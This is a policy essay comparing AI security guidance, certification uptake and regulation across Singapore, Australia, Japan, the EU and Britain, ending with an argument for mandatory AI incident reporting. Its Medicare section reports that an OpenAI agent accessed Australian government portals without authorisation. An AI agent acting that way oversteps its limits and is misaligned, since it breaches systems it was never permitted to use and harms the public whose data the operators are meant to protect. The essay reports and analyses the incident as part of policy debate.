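No agency appears to have published a count of the organisations that follow CSA's Guidelines, ASD's advice on AI suppliers or MIC's technical guidelines. There is also no public figure for how many Singaporean certificates include AI security. In October 2025, Tan congratulated some of the first organisations to complete certification in the new areas but gave no total.

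Tan cited survey results showing that more than eight in ten enterprises in Singapore had experienced at least one cyber incident in a year, and that 99% of those had suffered some harm to their business. These figures suggest that companies have good reason to improve their security, but they do not show which measures the companies had in place or whether any incident involved an AI system.

Britain has better data on a comparable certificate, also called Cyber Essentials. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reported a record 61,430 certificates, 20% more than a year earlier. Britain has about 1.4 million private businesses with employees, so at most a little over 4% of them could have been certified. The scheme started in 2014, costs a small firm a few hundred pounds at the basic level and is compulsory for some government contracts. Take-up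 of Singapore's marks could be higher, given its smaller economy and subsidies, but the British experience suggests that a voluntary certificate won't necessarily spread by itself.

In Australia, ASD reported that 15% of federal bodies had reached the second maturity level across all of the Essential Eight in 2024, down from 25% in 2023. Part of the fall is probably because ASD made some requirements stricter in late 2023. The result is still poor, since government policy already requires many of these bodies to implement the measures. It also comes from the agencies' own survey answers, and the national auditor has repeatedly found agencies' self-assessments too optimistic.

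These figures do not cover ASD's AI controls. An agency that has not mastered ordinary patching may well struggle to keep a register of AI agents, but this is an inference. ASD could collect data on this in its next survey by asking each agency how many AI agents it runs, how many of them are in the register, and how many need human approval for high-impact actions.

In Japan, MIC's guidelines are less than a year old, and the government has not published evidence of how many developers or providers use them. No one can measure the effect of Article 15 until it applies.

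### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. He called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has described the breach as unintentional.

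OpenAI's agent accessed the portal without authorisation. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, wrote that the breach also exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences. ASD's controls for AI agents would probably not have protected the portal, since they apply to agents that an agency runs itself. Its ordinary controls on websites and access were more relevant. ASD's May guide, which recommends isolating agents and limiting their permissions, was the relevant advice for OpenAI, but Australian law did not require the company to follow it.

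The government ordered a rapid review in September and published 18 recommendations on 10 November. It accepted all of them but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which weakness let the agent in or whether an existing control would have stopped it.

News reports described a firmer response than the review recommended. The Express Tribune carried a Reuters story titled *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), and *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) also mentions a dedicated regulator. Information Age added that the government planned "significant penalties". Under the third recommendation, however, the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting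 of AI safety incidents within a set time. The review also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company liable for not stopping its AI from causing harm. Companies will not know exactly what they must report, or how quickly, until the government writes the law.

Singapore reacted more cautiously. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, told parliament on 6 October that no government agency there had reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. She said further safeguards were under study (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 2 October, she had set out the general principle that the greater the potential impact of an AI system's action, the stronger the safeguards and human oversight should be (quoted in Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, 2026).

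A member of parliament asked whether AI developers had to notify Singapore promptly of such incidents. Tan said the government welcomed developers taking responsibility. He did not identify a duty to notify. He said Singapore would keep reviewing its reporting rules, but that organisations "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". This is sensible advice for a portal operator, who needs to detect intruders of every kind, though it does not explain how an operator that has missed an intrusion would find out about it.

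### Voluntary advice or binding rules

Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that it changes faster than law. ASD replaced its control on risky AI actions with a stricter one after three months. The EU adopted Article 15 in 2024, but its main effects will not begin until the end of 2027. The article does not name prompt injection, though its general wording can cover it.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this problem by requiring a result and leaving the method to guidance. A rule that no customer may see another customer's records would not need rewriting when attackers change their prompts. Such a broad duty is quick to write, but companies are left uncertain until someone supplies the details. When the EU tried something similar, companies asked for standards defining "appropriate" security, and the standards were late.

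CSA also keeps its advice voluntary because AI has so many different uses, but a law can set different requirements for a florist's chatbot and a hospital's. Singapore already requires licensed security firms and owners of critical infrastructure to hold different tiers of the Cyber Trust mark, and Teo's principle would support a similar distinction for AI.

Market size also matters. A foreign developer facing unusual local rules might delay or withhold a product in Singapore, which has about six million people. Australia's market is larger but still small by world standards. This argument against local rules is weaker for Japan, which has a larger market. It is also weaker against rules that copy an international standard or apply to the local organisation using the AI system. For example, Singapore could require its banks to limit what an AI agent can do in their systems, and an American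 developer would not have to change anything.

The best argument for binding rules is that buyers often cannot inspect what they buy. Suppose two suppliers offer the electricity company nearly identical assistants. One has spent S$80,000 on access limits and attack testing, while the other has spent nothing on either and charges less. Both assistants perform well in a demonstration. If the company cannot tell them apart, it has reason to choose the cheaper one, which gives the first supplier a reason to stop spending on security. Tan acknowledged that even large enterprises find it difficult to inspect their suppliers' security.

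Certificates are meant to solve this problem without a law, but they can work only if buyers ask for them and check their scope, and if suppliers expect to lose business without them. Low uptake in Britain suggests that many buyers do not ask for certificates.

Free-riding is a related problem. For example, a breach at a supplier with 200 business customers might cost each customer S$5,000, or S$1 million in total, but cost the supplier only S$50,000. If preventing the breach costs S$200,000, it is worth doing for the supplier and its customers together, but not for the supplier alone. Contracts could make the supplier pay for its customers' losses, but small customers usually have to accept standard terms, and the people whose records leak may have no contract with the supplier.

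Opponents of binding rules can answer that compulsion often produces paperwork instead of security. Their argument is supported by the fact that most Australian agencies fell short of the Essential Eight level set by government policy. But binding rules also have a benefit. The public knows about this shortfall because agencies have to report their progress, while nobody can say whether private companies following voluntary AI advice are doing better or worse.

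A duty to report AI incidents is easier to justify than a law requiring particular filters. It would require little work in a year without incidents, and it would not become outdated when attacks change. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have learned of it in August instead of September. The duty would have made no difference in June or July, when neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed the breach, so agencies would still have needed good monitoring of their own.
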